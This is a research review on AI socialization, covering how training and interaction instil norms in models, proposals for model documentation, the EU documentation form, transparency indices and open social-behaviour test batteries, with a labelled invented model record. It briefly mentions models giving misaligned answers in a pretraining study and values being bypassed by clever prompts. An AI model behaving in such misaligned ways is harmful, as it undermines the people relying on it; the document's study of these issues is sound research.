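# Shared infrastructure for evidence on AI socialization: model documentation, open evaluation batteries and population protocols

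## What AI socialization is and why its evidence is hard to combine

AI socialization is the process by which AI models and agents come to follow social norms, through training and through interaction with people or other agents. For example, training can lead a chatbot to decline to insult its user, and interaction can lead a population of agents to settle on one shared name for an object, as in an experiment called the naming game. Computer scientists, sociologists, economists and political scientists study this process, mostly with their own models, tests and set-ups, so their results are hard to combine.

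The term "socialization" comes from sociology, where Talcott Parsons made it central in the 1950s. He defined it as the part of learning through which people acquire "the requisite orientations for satisfactory functioning in a role". In *Whatever Happened to Socialization?*, Guhin, Calarco and Miller-Idriss (2021) trace how his account came to stand for a "downloading model", in which society copies its values into a passive learner. This model leaves out conflict, resistance and unequal power. They still want to keep the word because it captures the position of someone who enters a social world that they did not choose and can do little to change, and because people in other disciplines already understand it.

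The picture of socialization as downloading fits a model better than it fits a child, since a developer chooses most of what the model learns from. This raises a direct question about power. *Making Political Beings*, an invitation to an International Political Science Association (IPSA) panel, asks who decides which values, histories and political assumptions AI systems should learn.

### Three uses of one phrase

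Some writers use "AI socialization" to mean training, in which a developer shapes a model until it behaves acceptably. Others use it to mean agents adapting to one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, treats socialization as the convergence, behavioural change and lasting influence that sustained interaction might produce among agents on the platform Moltbook.

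A third group addresses influence in the opposite direction, from machines to people. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, warns that people may come to align their values with those of chatbots, or of whoever controls the chatbots. *Role Reversals*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, reports concern that chatbots are already reshaping people's words, thoughts and actions. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* describes AI companions as seemingly responsive partners to which young children readily attribute intentions, and raises the possibility that children will form pseudo-social relationships with them.

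*The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models* (Jia and Zhao, 2025) reviews 270 studies and divides them in a similar way, into work on the minds researchers attribute to models, interactions among models, and effects on people. The match is loose because the first group covers the traits a model appears to have, regardless of their origin. The division still matters when pooling results. A model may follow norms well because of its training yet not change its behavior in a group of other agents, and neither result shows how it affects the people who talk to it.

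### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Because the text is full of people arguing, apologizing and deferring to one another, the base model already reproduces a good deal of social behaviour. Alignment therefore does not start from a blank slate, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) puts it.

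Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences as a numerical reward. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with a higher predicted reward, using a penalty to keep it close to its starting point. Some developers also use written principles and have a model do much of the judging.

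Because of the penalty, two models with identical post-training can behave quite differently if they behaved differently beforehand. In the standard theory, when a model chooses between two actions, the odds after RLHF equal the odds before it, multiplied by an exponential factor that depends on the difference in reward. Suppose RLHF multiplies the odds of breaking some rule by 0.135. A model that initially broke the rule half the time would then break it about 12 percent of the time, while one that initially broke it 90 percent of the time would still break it about 55 percent of the time.

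An agent is a language model that a developer has set up to act over many steps, usually with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. It adapts through its context, the text it is given at each step, which includes its instructions and whatever other agents have written. Erasing the context also erases the adaptation, unless a memory store has kept it. Chance also affects an agent's output, because models do not always pick the most probable next word and can answer the same question differently on different tries.

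### Whether training deserves the word

Collins, a sociologist of science, denies that learning from the internet is socialization. He argues that children are socialized first in the family, where they acquire spoken language and moral concepts, then at school, and then in a profession. The family stage works because it is narrow. Carers call the same object by the same name every time, and he speculates that this is how a child first grasps truth. A language model starts partway through the school stage, on written text from every group at once, including cranks. It becomes fluent because nearly everyone online writes fluently, but the text gives it no stable substance to learn. Collins argues that a conscious learner would have the same problem. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family, and concludes that the child would be no better placed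 than the model. He calls the work of human raters retrospective socialization, because they act as surrogate parents who arrive late. The part about infancy is conjecture, as he says himself, and his examples come from early versions of ChatGPT, but his point about the order of the stages does not depend on either.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, share the worry about the order of training and propose to change it. Today's models learn skills first and values afterwards, and Aydin and colleagues think this leaves the values superficial and easy to bypass with a clever prompt. They would use existing models to rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I" that reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple matters to hard ones, with values present from the first token. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example,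 would be placed inside a sentence about reading it today. They answer the objection that nobody can write down the right values by pointing out that children absorb values without a written code. Some might also object that customers want a neutral base model, but they reply that an unaligned one is hardly neutral.

The essay contains no experiment, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests something close to its claim about timing. The study raised the share of pretraining text that portrays AI behaving well, then gave all its models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added text gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. This suggests that the effects of early exposure can outlast later training. However, a model given extra text about *misaligned* AI also gave misaligned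 answers less often than the ordinary model, which one would not expect from an analogy with upbringing. The experiment did not test the first-person rewriting.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, dispense with the family altogether and model socialization as learning the tradeoffs that people reward. Their agent must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Many copies of it face the same choice at once; copies that take the rewarded action multiply by some factor m, and the others vanish. Say that people reward the task in 80 percent of rounds. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. A population in which every copy does so dies out in the first round that rewards conduct. If a share f chooses the task and p is the frequency with which people reward it, the population's long-run growth rate is

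log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. The best division is therefore 80 to 20, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that starts without knowing p can estimate it by counting which action people reward in each situation. When the rewards reflect human judgments, Brennan and colleagues call that learning socialization.

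They also ask how easily later training undoes it. An idealized agent that has met a situation 139 times, and seen people reward conduct every time, needs roughly 139 contrary lessons from training that rewards only the task before its disposition reverses. But the median time to a first violation, by their formula √(2 × 139 × ln 2), is about 14 lessons. In small neural networks trained to predict which action people would reward, the outcome depended mostly on memory. Networks that kept rehearsing their whole history had a 0.12 probability of violating the rule after 21 task-only lessons per situation, while for networks that trained only on the newest data the probability was above 0.97 after three or four.

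The 80-to-20 result is fragile, because always choosing the task is best if each copy faces its own independent judge. The model also does not distinguish good norms from bad ones, since the agent learns whatever its environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues have proposed an experiment on a language model to test whether any of these results hold for one. Until someone runs it, the theory is mainly useful for deciding what to measure, namely how the violation rate changes as the task becomes more valuable and how much contrary training a norm survives.

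Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, start from research on animals, where a norm is a regularity that persists because of how members of a group react to those who keep or break it. This requires that members can affect one another, that each has something at stake, and that they have a means of acting on that stake. Anagnou and Salge add that similar groups must be able to settle on different regularities; otherwise the structure of the situation has fixed the outcome. They accept that fine-tuning is social maintenance, since raters reward conformity, but consider it a peculiar sort. The designers of RLHF supply the stake along with the reward, whereas a trainer who gives a dog a treat acts on a stake the dog already has. After deployment the reward is gone, but the behaviour remains as what they call an emulated regularity, one that was maintained somewhere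 else. To find out whether a deployed group of agents has a norm of its own, a researcher has to cut the channels through which the agents affect each other's stakes and see whether the regularity disappears.

A questionnaire given to a single model cannot do that. Researchers persuaded by Anagnou and Salge will run interventions on groups, while those persuaded by Aydin and colleagues will compare pretraining texts, and both may publish their results as evidence about socialization.

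### Two teams and one model

Even researchers who agree on what to measure can fail to learn anything from each other's results. In an invented example, teams in Leeds and Turin each use 50 questions to test nominally the same model for conformity, meaning how often it drops its own answer in favour of a majority's. The Leeds team reports 38 percent and the Turin team 12 percent, a gap that chance would rarely produce with samples of that size.

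| | Leeds | Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The one on offer in March | The one on offer in June |
| Instructions | None beyond the question | "Give your own considered view" |
| Test | Factual questions, named answers | Opinion questions, secret ballot |
| Group size | Three simulated participants | Seven simulated participants |
| Conformity | 38% | 12% |

Any of the four differences could matter. Anagnou and Salge discuss experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which conformity rose with the size of the majority. Turin had the larger majority but got the lower figure, so if the effect holds for this model, something else must have outweighed it. That may be the ballot, since Bito and colleagues (2026) found more conformity when votes carried names than when they were secret. The developer may also have done further post-training between March and June. Zhu and colleagues found that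 instruction tuning cut conformity sharply in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, so even if the teams knew about an update, they would not know how large an effect to expect.

Four differences with two settings each make sixteen possible experiments, and the teams have run two of them. If each factor acted independently of the others, five well-chosen runs could separate their effects. Choosing those runs would require the table, which only the reader has in this imagined case, because each paper gives just the model's name, a sentence about the test and the headline percentage.

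In a similar case, ChatGPT gave Collins a list of his own books that included invented and garbled titles, and he used it as an example in a paper. An anonymous referee tried a later version, got no such errors, and called the paper outdated. The referee could not tell why the errors were absent. Collins pointed out that the referee might have worded the question differently or been lucky, or that the developer might have added a check against lists of real books or made some deeper repair.

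### The proposed parts and who proposed them

Model documentation is a structured record of how a model was made, configured, tested and changed. It would fill in the first two rows of the table. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, already supports part of this idea. It asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested, their methods and the uncertainty in their results.

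An open evaluation battery, a fixed set of tests that everyone gives and scores in the same way, would solve the problem in the third row. The MIT Media Lab, with the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley, has begun a similar project called the Open Benchmark for the Human Impact of AI, which aims to create a standard structure for benchmarks and a shared repository of them. Its subject is human flourishing, so it mostly concerns AI's effect on people. The LessWrong post *toward a public science of model behavior* argues more broadly that public tests greatly advanced the measurement of capabilities and could do the same for behaviour. It says the main difficulty is that defining appropriate behaviour is much harder than checking whether a program runs.

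Group size is part of a population protocol, a written specification of a group study that is complete enough for others to repeat it. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue for new protocols in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. Psychologists have long disputed whether a person's character or their situation better explains what they do, and an interactionist studies how the two combine. Older research on groups of learning machines could concentrate on the situation because its agents began with no knowledge. Agents built on language models start with a great deal of knowledge, including expectations about social life. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe each agent's state as a function of what it observes and what the others convey to it, which depends on everyone's current state. Testing agents one at a time leaves out this feedback loop.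 To study it, they call for theory that covers both traits and interaction, methods of causal inference, measures from information theory, and a "sociology of machines". The article does not provide a protocol ready for a laboratory to use.

Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026), in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, come nearest to a joint programme. They reviewed 35 studies from 2009 to 2024 of how software agents can work out a group's norms, and found that half had no experiment or used only small, toy-like environments. In the first phase of their roadmap, they call for public platforms on which norms can emerge, change and be violated, standard measures such as accuracy and adaptability, and simple protocols for sharing norms. These protocols are for agents to tell each other which norms they have inferred, not for specifying a study so that others can repeat it. Only two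 of the works they found used large language models, so the roadmap is also based largely on an older kind of agent.

The last part is a common format for results, which would let a third party compare the Leeds and Turin studies without contacting either team. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one, called Every Eval Ever, which grew out of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It stores the details of an evaluation in a single machine-readable record with four blocks of metadata, including who produced the result and how, and which model they tested and how they accessed it. Such a format can include only what the teams wrote down, so it depends on the other three parts. No single proposal appears to combine all four, and even the norm-identification roadmap does not include documenting the models in its first phase.

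## Standard model documentation: what it should record and what developers disclose

Model documentation began as separate forms for datasets, models and products. Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, describe a dataset and how it was collected. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, cover a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. System cards followed in 2022 and explain how a whole product works, since a model may be only one of its components. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, report that model cards and system cards have become more or less standard, but developers seldom use the other forms. They suspect developers are afraid of revealing unlawful use of data.

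Developers can use a standard model card and still skip the harder sections. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least.

### The European Union's form

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to document it. One way to comply is to follow the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which has a *Model Documentation Form* in its appendix. Signatories can skip the form but must still record the same information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have a further year.

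The company uses the form to record the model's name and versions, its release date, any model it derives from, its architecture and size, its licence and its intended uses. It then describes the training process, where the data came from and how it was filtered, and the computation and energy used in training. The suggested length is 400 words for the training process, 300 for how the company obtained and selected its data, and 200 for the reasons for the main design choices.

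Three audiences may see parts of the form. Companies that build products on the model receive their part without asking. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, has to request each entry, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities go through the AI Office. All three may see the types of data, their origin and how they were filtered, but only the AI Office and national authorities may see the training process, the reasons for design choices and any measures against bias in the data. The precision of some numbers also depends on the reader. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters (weights) to two significant figures, while the others get a range, such as 15 to 50 billion.

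Independent researchers are not among the three audiences. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented, although the AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The most useful rule for research is that companies must update the documentation when a model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

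### Training data and filtering

A norm in a model's answers may come from its pretraining data, later training, or the instructions in its prompt. Without a description of the training data, researchers cannot distinguish the effect of pretraining from the effects of the other two.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tried to trace models' political opinions back to their training data. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data is public and does not overlap. They randomly sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, and also examined two post-training datasets for OLMo 3. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of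 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining data and 4.46 to 6.28 in the post-training data. Only 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents leaned either way. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier missed more left-leaning items than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Next, Ceron and colleagues compared data and models on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. They scored a dataset's stance on an issue as

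(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, from six wordings, twelve sets of instructions and thirty tries. Over seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88. It reached 0.96 for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

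Each of these correlations rests on eight points, one per issue, and Ceron and colleagues state that they do not establish cause. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the issues. If two corpora correlate at 0.96, a model that correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus must correlate at between 0.71 and 0.98 with the other. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably fit OLMo 3's data quite well too. The study is good evidence that these models share the general slant of web text, but much weaker evidence that differences between corpora explain differences between models. Testing the second claim requires changing the data while keeping the later training the same, as *Alignment Pretraining* did.

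Filtering seems to have affected the strength of a stance more than its direction. The least filtered corpora, The Pile and RefinedWeb, leaned the same way as OLMo 3's data on all eight issues, but the strength of their stances differed significantly on foreign and economic policy. Readers could not explain such differences from a record that named only the sources of the text.

Few models permit this kind of study. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Even among the three model families that Ceron and colleagues chose, only OLMo 3 had public data for both pretraining and post-training.

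### Post-training, raters and written principles

Researchers need a description of post-training to tell whether it created, removed or hid a trait. Having the base model as well helps a great deal. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, had both for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Meta turned the base model into the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model.

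In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Instruct's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. A prompt's position along this direction is its partisan score. On 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 and Instruct's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. Given the opening words "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while Instruct called the topic complex and summarized arguments from several sides.

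Tam also identified five internal features linked to political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in Instruct. When she strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but Instruct still described them neutrally. She concludes that post-training left the partisan knowledge in place but cut its connection to the output.

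That conclusion fits the individual features better than the whole partisan direction. Tam's earlier work produced partisan text from Instruct by pushing it along the whole direction, and at the same setting that push moves the score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature does. So the connection still works if the push is strong enough. Tam also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison of score ranges. She found the direction in Instruct, so the base model's scores may partly measure something other than partisanship. The change in the text does not depend on the scores, but it comes from a single small model.

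OLMo 3 kept its left-leaning stances through post-training, while Llama became neutral. The studies used different tests, which may explain the different results. Ceron and colleagues asked for agreement or disagreement, which leaves no room for a balanced answer, while Tam let the model write freely. Tam makes the same argument about earlier reports of left-leaning models. In both studies, political content was present before post-training began, so a record that covered only post-training would omit part of the explanation.

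The record should also describe the raters whose choices guided the training: how many there were, where they lived, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. Without these details, a researcher can show that a model prefers indirect refusals, for example, but cannot attribute the preference to any group of people. A sample entry in the *Model Documentation Form* describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", without identifying whose preferences they were. Annotation methods go in a separate field that only regulators may see.

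Documentation should include the full text of a developer's written principles, their date and how the developer used them. Some developers train models on these principles, while others may only publish them as policy. If a model refuses to flatter users and was trained on a principle against flattery, the refusal is probably a norm the developer meant to instil. Without such a principle, it may be a by-product of the data, and there is less reason to expect it in the next version.

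### The set-up at the time of the test

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a company places before whatever the user types. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its app measures the model and the prompt together. If the chatbot always gives way to the user, training may have made it deferential, or the prompt may tell it to be agreeable. Another company that builds on the same model will write its own prompt, so without the original text, nobody knows whether the result applies to that company's chatbot.

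To support claims about lasting change, the documentation has to record whether an agent kept its context or had a memory store. An agent may still follow a group's convention a day later because the convention survived in one of these, not because interaction changed the agent itself. Memory also reduces the effective sample size. When an agent can see its earlier answers, 50 questions are no longer 50 independent trials. The usual correction divides the number of questions n by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between answers. With n = 50 and r = 0.1, the questions provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

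The list of tools shows what an agent could have done. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a secret by email, so good behaviour is only informative if the agent had the means to behave badly. An agent with web search may also find the test questions online, along with a discussion of the right answers. The same entry should record any approval steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, lists four browser agents that stop for the user's approval before high-risk steps such as payments. If one of these agents never overspends, it may be because the user refused the payments.

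Developers often reuse a model's name for a new version, as may have happened between the Leeds test in March and the Turin test in June. Documentation should therefore identify the exact version with a dated identifier and, for a downloadable model, a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. It should also record the precision of the weights, because companies often round them to make a model cheaper to run (quantization). Without these details, a team that fails to replicate a result can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or whether they tested something else.

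The dates of model updates matter most in studies that run for weeks. If a group of agents switches from one convention to another in the same week that the provider updates the model, the update alone may explain the switch. Researchers also need the model's withdrawal date, because nobody outside the company can repeat the study after that. The transparency chapter of the European Union's rules requires companies to keep old documentation for ten years, but it does not require them to keep the old model available.

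### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using their main models as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

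The average in 2024 was 58, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change its criteria. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. Half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some cases of decline are clear, however. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

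The table sets the fields that research on socialization needs beside the EU form and the results of the index.

| Field | EU form | Transparency Index, 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and filtering | Origin and filtering for all three audiences, subject matter for regulators only | 8 disclosed none of five basic properties, such as size and languages |
| Post-training method | Regulators only | About half disclosed the stages of training and their objectives |
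| Raters | Annotation methods, regulators only | Part of data acquisition, average score 31% |
| Written principles | No separate field | Part of behaviour policy, average score 67% |
| System prompt | No field | Part of behaviour policy, average score 67% |
| Memory | No field | No indicator |
| Tools | No field | 9 disclosed which agent protocols they support |
| Exact version | Identifier for all, hash or web address for regulators | 7 disclosed a protocol for naming and retiring versions |
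| Changes and withdrawal | Updated record, no withdrawal date | All 13 had a change log |

The last two rows show that a company can earn a point without helping researchers much. Every company publishes a change log, but six do not explain how they name and retire versions. A researcher may therefore learn that a model changed in June but not how to request the May version.

According to the index, 12 of the 13 companies published results from their own tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Such overlap is a problem for social tests as well as mathematics tests, because a model that has seen the questions may simply recall the approved answers.

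Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing much about its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their main models, but they disclosed only one of the five basic properties of the training data, its size.

Documentation of agents has its largest gaps on behaviour. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 45 fields, including memory and tools, for each of 30 agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17 percent), including 135 of the 240 on safety (56 percent). The entries they could fill in averaged 14 words. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, the available tests mostly cover the underlying model, but Staufer and colleagues point out that planning, tools and memory also shape what an agent does. They invited the developers to correct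 their entries, and four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

Outside researchers fill some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored how thoroughly each one evaluated seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62. The comparison favors third parties because Reuel and colleagues found their papers by searching for evaluations and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but included developer reports that evaluated nothing and scored them 0.

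The trend within a single company is easier to interpret. Meta's score for reporting on bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 to 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. An interviewee from a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sales or "if regulation forces us".

Third parties can find out little about the raters. Only 12 percent of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation, and outside studies hardly covered it, because the necessary information is inside the companies, as is information about where the data came from. Outsiders can test whether a finished model is polite, but the tests won't show who taught it to be.

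### How the records fit together

Several companies may each hold part of the record for one agent. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents by filling in templates, and Breeze automatically picks one of OpenAI's models to run them. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, HubSpot can tell which model answered, and the customer knows what went into the template. The Code of Practice divides documentation in a similar way. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to document only its own change, and it names the original in a field for model dependencies. The two records can be joined only if both companies use the same identifier.

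Documentation also needs agreed units. One developer may measure its data in tokens and another in documents, so the EU form requires a definition of the unit beside the number. Blank entries need a shared code too. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" if they found no public information and "None" if they confirmed that a feature is absent. Anyone who combines studies needs this distinction, because an agent known to lack memory supports different conclusions from one whose memory is undocumented. Wan and colleagues add the case of a company that doesn't have a figure itself. They usually give it credit if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure.

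Developers may come to share a vocabulary without a treaty. Wan and colleagues note that Google's safety framework now includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code of Practice also lists. But five of the 13 companies they cover, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, had not signed the Code in any form, and California's transparency law for frontier developers adds its own requirements. Unless documentation forms use the same identifiers and units, each new rule will produce another description of the same model that researchers have to match to the others by hand.

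### Objections to fuller records

Companies have real reasons to keep their training data secret. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits, which make naming sources costly, and the view that heavy spending on computing is a competitive advantage. But IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs, so full disclosure is at least possible. Its example may not persuade a larger developer, since IBM put the cost of its model at 10 million dollars and had far less to protect. Tiered access is a better answer. The EU form already gives exact figures to one reader and ranges to another. It has no tier for vetted researchers, but adding one could give them the raters' instructions or a sample of the data.

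Some information could also help people do harm. The text of a system prompt may help a user get around it, and Ceron and colleagues warn that knowledge of how data relates to political stances could help propagandists. The risk depends on the level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their model's weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Most of the fields in the table above carry less risk than descriptions of these protections. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the date of an update or that memory was switched off.

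The work involved is a weaker objection for most fields. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare a report, with up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. A lot of the work is searching for facts that already exist. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent look for public information about six companies, it found more than the human team on an average of 13 indicators per company and less on 8. Experts still had to check its findings because some only looked relevant. A developer has an easier job than an outsider because the version, dates, tools and memory settings are all in the software that runs the model and could be copied into the record automatically.

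The objection that companies will fill in the forms with empty answers is harder to answer, because some already do. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results. Earlier editions of the Transparency Index awarded a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", so Wan and colleagues tightened the criteria. Machine-readable fields can reduce this vagueness. In the index, two people scored every indicator separately and disagreed on 138 of 1,300, often enough to show that free text leaves room for judgment. A field that accepts only a date or a number leaves less room and can feed directly into a common format for test results, although the entry can still be false.

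An outside laboratory can catch some false entries by confirming a hash, repeating a published test or comparing a base model with its post-trained version, as Tam did. It can check the raters' instructions or the contents of a private dataset only if the developer gives it access. Such access is uncommon so far. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of their 30 agents.

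The objections therefore apply mainly to the data and the raters. The version, dates, system prompt, memory and tools are easy to record and mostly safe to publish, and publishing them would settle many disputes over whether two teams tested the same thing. Developers could publish these first and share the contested fields through tiered access.

### A completed record

The record below describes Tern 4, an invented model. In this example, it is the model that the Leeds and Turin teams tested for conformity. Both teams used its programming interface (API), through which software sends questions directly to the model. The May update is an obvious possible cause of the drop from 38 to 12 percent. The Turin team can check this by running their own test on the March version, which remains available until the end of the year.

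| Field | Entry | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Version | tern-4-0302 (March) and tern-4-0518 (May); weights rounded to 8 bits; hash for each | Everyone |
| Dates | Released 2 March 2026; May version became the default on 18 May; March version withdrawn on 31 December | Everyone |
| Change in May | DPO on 40,000 new comparisons, 6,000 of them about keeping a correct answer under social pressure | Everyone |
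| Pretraining data | 9 trillion tokens up to August 2025: 71% web pages, 14% code, 9% books and papers, 6% forums; 83% English | Everyone |
| Licensed sources | Names and contract terms | Regulators |
| Filtering | A classifier removed 11% of web pages as abusive; error rate on dialects not measured | Everyone |
| Post-training before release | Supervised fine-tuning on 220,000 examples, then DPO on 310,000 comparisons | Everyone |
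| Raters | 412 contractors in Kenya and Ireland; three per comparison, unanimous on 58% | Everyone |
| Raters' instructions | Full text, with all revisions | Vetted researchers |
| Written principles | Version 2.1 of 1 February 2026; raters applied them, and no model acted as judge | Everyone |
| System prompt | API: none. App: full text, with the date of each change | Everyone |
| Memory | API: none. App: summaries of earlier chats since 18 May | Everyone |
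| Tools | API: none by default. App: web search | Everyone |
| Overlap with tests | 2 of 14 social test sets found in the pretraining data, both named | Everyone |
| Outside check | A university laboratory confirmed both hashes and repeated the published tests; it had no access to the pretraining data | Everyone |

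## Open evaluation batteries for social behaviour

The Leeds and Turin teams could learn from a full record of Tern 4 which version each had tested, but their scores still wouldn't be comparable because they gave different tests. A shared evaluation battery would solve that problem. A battery is open if anyone can get its questions, scoring code and raw answers. There doesn't seem to be a standard battery for social behaviour yet, but researchers have built tests of four things it would need to cover: knowledge of norms, learning of unfamiliar norms, use of norms in conversation, and cooperation in games between a few agents.

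### How a question becomes a score

The makers of a battery must first choose a trait narrow enough to measure. "Understands social norms" is too vague. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measures a narrower ability, predicting Americans' average view of whether a behaviour is appropriate in a given place.

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to get 555 scenarios. Because every behaviour appears in every situation, a model can't do well just by rating reading high and fighting low everywhere. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average rating for each scenario served as the right answer.

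The instructions and settings must then stay fixed, though even a careful team can't always give every model the same conditions. Strimling and colleagues gave the model the scale, asked for the average rating that US respondents would give, to two decimals, and told it not to comment. To prevent a misreading, they explained that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding it. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.5 for GPT-4.5 and to 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose temperature scale is half as long. They could not set it for GPT-5.

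The model answered each question five times, and its answers were averaged. For "read in church", GPT-4.5's average was 2.73, which could have come from answers of 2.50, 2.75, 2.80, 2.75 and 2.85 (invented here for illustration). People's average was 6.43, so the model's rating was 3.70 points too low. Its score on the whole test is the average size of such errors, ignoring whether they are too high or too low. Otherwise, errors in opposite directions would offset each other. GPT-4.5 rated reading on a downtown sidewalk 3.19 points too high, so averaging the two signed errors would give an error of only about a quarter of a point.

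A program can do this rule-based scoring, but free-form answers need a human or a model as judge. People are slow and expensive. A model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but the score then depends on how accurate its verdicts are, so researchers compare a sample of them with people's. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 people to review its judge across 300 verdicts, and their median rating for agreement was 4 out of 5.

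The last step is to publish the questions, the code and the raw outputs. The outputs become more valuable with time because developers retire models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in summer 2025, so nobody can ask it again about reading in church, but anyone with its stored answers could still score them by a different rule.

### Knowledge of norms

GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings, and its average error was smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. In a second round in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 percent.

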